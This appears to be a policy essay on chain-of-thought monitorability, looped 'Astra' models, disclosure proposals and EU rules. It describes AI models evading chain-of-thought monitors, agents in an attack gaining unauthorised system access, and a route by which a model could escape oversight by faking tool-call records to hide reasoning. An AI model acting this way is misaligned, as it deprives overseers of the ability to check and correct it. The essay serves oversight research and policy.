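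Developers suffer some of the damage themselves. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) point out in *Suspicious Minds* that the agents in the July attack also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems. Customers may also avoid agents that nobody can monitor. But developers suffer these harms only after something goes wrong, while they save money from the first day.

### What developers have recommended

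In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers to agree on standard evaluations of monitorability and to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. They also asked developers to weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, developers might go back to an earlier version.

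The paper suggests that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought and, if they release the model, explain their decision in the system card. It also allows a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published a brief called *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. It says developers should, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work until interpretability methods give similar insight. It also recommends publishing evaluations, avoiding training that makes chains of thought "look nice", and treating monitorability as a key safety feature.

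"All else equal" weakens the recommendation, because a developer considers an opaque design only when it offers some advantage. The Forum gives one easy example, in which a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. A large gain in capability for a modest loss of legibility is harder to judge, and the brief describes its recommendations as one consideration among many. Astra might not go against the preference, since at its stated depth it still has to write out long chains of reasoning.

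Neither document recommends publishing chains of thought, and both warn that doing so could push developers to train the reasoning to look acceptable, which would make it less informative. An operator relying on these recommendations would therefore get scores for a closed model but might not get the reasoning text they are based on.

### Redwood's reporting proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that developers regularly publish enough information for outsiders to judge such trade-offs. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Outside researchers could then study a new design while the company could still easily abandon it.

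A third party would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture itself. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements might be enough. Companies would also disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors.

The second measure compares growth in no-CoT ability with growth in overall ability. Redwood suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company would calculate the index once from ordinary results and once from tests without written reasoning, after fine-tuning the model on similar tasks to bring out its full ability. If a new method raises the no-CoT score much more than past gains in overall ability would predict, the method probably makes latent reasoning easier.

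Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability roughly every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check the company's description of them and run their own experiments. They would publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that explains which designs it considers a threat to monitorability, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into these designs.

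These disclosures would reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood thinks the public interest justifies. OpenAI set a precedent in November 2026 by publishing the perplexity of its pretrained models, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish perplexity alongside no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. This would be an easier but less reliable version of Redwood's growth comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining and varies with how a developer splits text into tokens.

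### Reading an invented report

The following figures are an invented example of what a company might publish. Depth is given as a multiple of Gemma 3 1B's depth, which is 1,954 by Redwood's method.

| | Model A, last year's release | Model B, new release | Model C, internal prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in normal use | 5.7 | 11.4 | 286 |
| Greatest depth at which it works well | 5.7 | 45.7 | 286 |
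| Overall score | 150 | 158 | 157 |
| No-CoT score | 110 | 121 | 135 |
| Agents exchange vectors | No | No | Yes |

Model B's depth in normal use is 11.4 × 1,954, or about 22,300. That is above the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues give as the limit for open models that reason in text, but not by much, so B would still have to write out a long plan.

Only the second row shows that B loops through its layers rather than just having more of them than A, because an ordinary model has no setting that would make it four times deeper. The company could therefore quadruple the depth of B's unwritten reasoning without building a new model. Redwood's proposal doesn't require the second row, but Sheffield and colleagues say that the greatest depth at which a model performs well could be informative.

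Suppose that in the company's past models, each extra point of overall score came with 0.8 extra points of no-CoT score. B's overall score is 8 points above A's, so we would expect its no-CoT score to be 6.4 points higher, but it is 11 points higher. If earlier models were never more than 2 points off this trend, the extra 4.6 points need an explanation.

Looping is one possible cause, but B may also have had better training. To tell which, the company could train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without. If the loops added 1 point to the overall score and 4 to the no-CoT score, the no-CoT gain would be 3.2 points more than the trend predicts. Loops would then probably explain most of B's excess too, if small models are a good guide to large ones.

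Model C is the most worrying entry. It's no more capable overall than B, but it can do far more reasoning without writing it down. Its agents also exchange vectors, so measuring how much unwritten reasoning one agent can do may understate what a group can do. Readers should check whether the company's policy would allow it to release C, and what evidence the policy would require first.

These figures don't show whether B's written reasoning is honest or how often a monitor catches B's misbehaviour. A reader would need the monitorability results and the outside review to judge those.

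### Whether outsiders could verify it

Interviews are an easy form of verification, but they work only if employees can speak freely. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 position paper. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, they had raised concerns about keeping AI systems legible. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang says it accused her of accessing an executive's email. OpenAI says that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

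Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee might now hesitate to tell an outside verifier that a published depth is wrong. A verifier who could inspect the model's configuration would rely less on employees to speak up.

Companies can also limit what reviewers do with the evidence. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

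Without verification, outsiders have to infer depth from behaviour. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which a model must track the values of variables through a series of calculations without writing anything down. Astra managed about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. The paper's author finds this surprising given Pachocki's statement about depth, but accepts that the result proves nothing by itself.

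### Should any step towards opacity be off limits?

O'Keefe and Winter hold that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. Others fear that the use of latent reasoning will increase gradually. Rob Miles, whom *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, expected OpenAI to start with a little and steadily add more, because there is no clear place to stop. Competitors that see the gains may do the same. On this view, the safest limit is no latent reasoning at all, because everyone can recognise that limit.

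The difficulty is that ordinary progress also makes reasoning less readable. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons:

- Models' reasoning increasingly blends with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning.
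- Better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write nothing.

A ban on loops wouldn't directly affect any of these, and a ban on every change that weakens monitoring would rule out most improvements in pretraining. This is a good objection to a limit of zero, but it doesn't justify adding another cause of decline to the three that Pachocki lists.

Pachocki also warned that confused reporting about Astra could start a race to abandon readable reasoning, since rivals who think OpenAI has already done so have less reason to protect their own. This risk is another argument for verified disclosure. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the online dispute over Astra to arguing about a public company's finances without audited accounts, and called for legislation to establish independent technical assessments.

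### Are loops just more layers?

Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* also argues that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one with the same maximum depth. It may even be easier to inspect. A commenter who experimented with Ouro found that each loop ends in a valid token, and that this token is the same in every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could focus on the few tokens that change between loops, but the changes don't show why they happened, and many affected only phrasing.

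The post's author is still more concerned about looped models in general, because a developer could train one mostly with few loops and raise the number later. That worked for Huginn, but another study cited in the post found that performance became unpredictable when models ran more loops than they had in training.

So the comparison with extra layers is fair for a model as it runs today, but it does not account for the developer later running the same model at greater depth, which they could do. A limit on depth should cover the greatest depth at which a model works well, as in the second row of the invented report.

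Researchers disagree about where to set that limit. Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposed a threshold of about 100,000 serial operations between pieces of text, which would allow about 250 passes through a model like GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objected and suggested a number in the hundreds, which the post's author takes to mean layers. By that standard, Astra may already be near or past the limit.

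The post starts from what a model would need to escape oversight. After the Hugging Face attack, its author thinks a model might only need to find a way to fake tool-call records, which could then hide further reasoning. A model with twice GPT-4's depth probably couldn't devise a robust way to do this, but one with ten or twenty times GPT-4's depth might. This is a guess, but it is a more useful starting point than an arbitrary number because researchers can test how much unwritten reasoning such a plan takes.

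### Do alignment and internal monitoring matter more?

In Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm and says there is no substitute for it. A well-aligned model with short reasoning may well be safer than a badly aligned one that writes everything down.

But a developer has to know that the model is well aligned, and some of OpenAI's evidence for this came from monitors that read Astra's reasoning. Pachocki himself writes that being able to check alignment techniques empirically is arguably even more important now than the techniques themselves.

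Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. Such monitors might eventually replace written reasoning, but the Forum judged in January that interpretability did not yet provide similar insight. Nobody has shown that today's interpretability tools can recover a long method. A developer that switched to an opaque architecture now would have nothing to replace written reasoning.

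Some critics think chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to coordinate around. A result from the UK AI Security Institute gives them some support. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor in a simulation, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result, though the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The result is a reason to use a monitor from a different model family and to run an actions-only monitor as well, but it doesn't show that investigators would be better off without the chain of thought.

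### What binds developers now

OpenAI's best-known commitment is to avoid supervising its models' reasoning during training. Pachocki writes that the company has "strived to maintain" this rule, which describes an effort rather than a guarantee. OpenAI hid the chain of thought in o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look good. The rule gets harder to apply as reasoning is mixed with supervised messages and tool calls. Companies can also break such a rule by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally put training pressure on chains of thought.

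A ban on all training of chains of thought could also do harm. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising some reasoning steps could substantially improve alignment. A ban would also rule out the approach of Bakker and Anwar, who have since trained chains of thought to be more informative without using a monitor.

A rule about training also doesn't limit architecture. OpenAI promised more broadly in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate how alignment generalises. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Because OpenAI didn't name the limit, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise. Pachocki wants companies' own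 commitments to become widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement. Its AI Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose models, who can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, took effect on August 2, 2026, a month before Astra's release.

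OpenAI has signed the code. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), signatories must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The report must cover the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports from external evaluators. For every relevant evaluation, it must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs so that people outside the company can assess the work.

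ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safety measures a signatory to the code can use, along with filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that risk assessment should take account of the computing resources available when a model runs. For a looped model, that could reasonably include the number of loops. But the code predates the formal definition of opaque serial depth, so it can't require that figure by name.

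A change of architecture may also bring more outside scrutiny. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip independent evaluation if it shows that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which partly depends on the two having similar architectures. A developer that switched from an ordinary transformer to a deeply looped one would find it harder to show this. The report still goes to the AI Office, so an operator choosing between two models may not see it.
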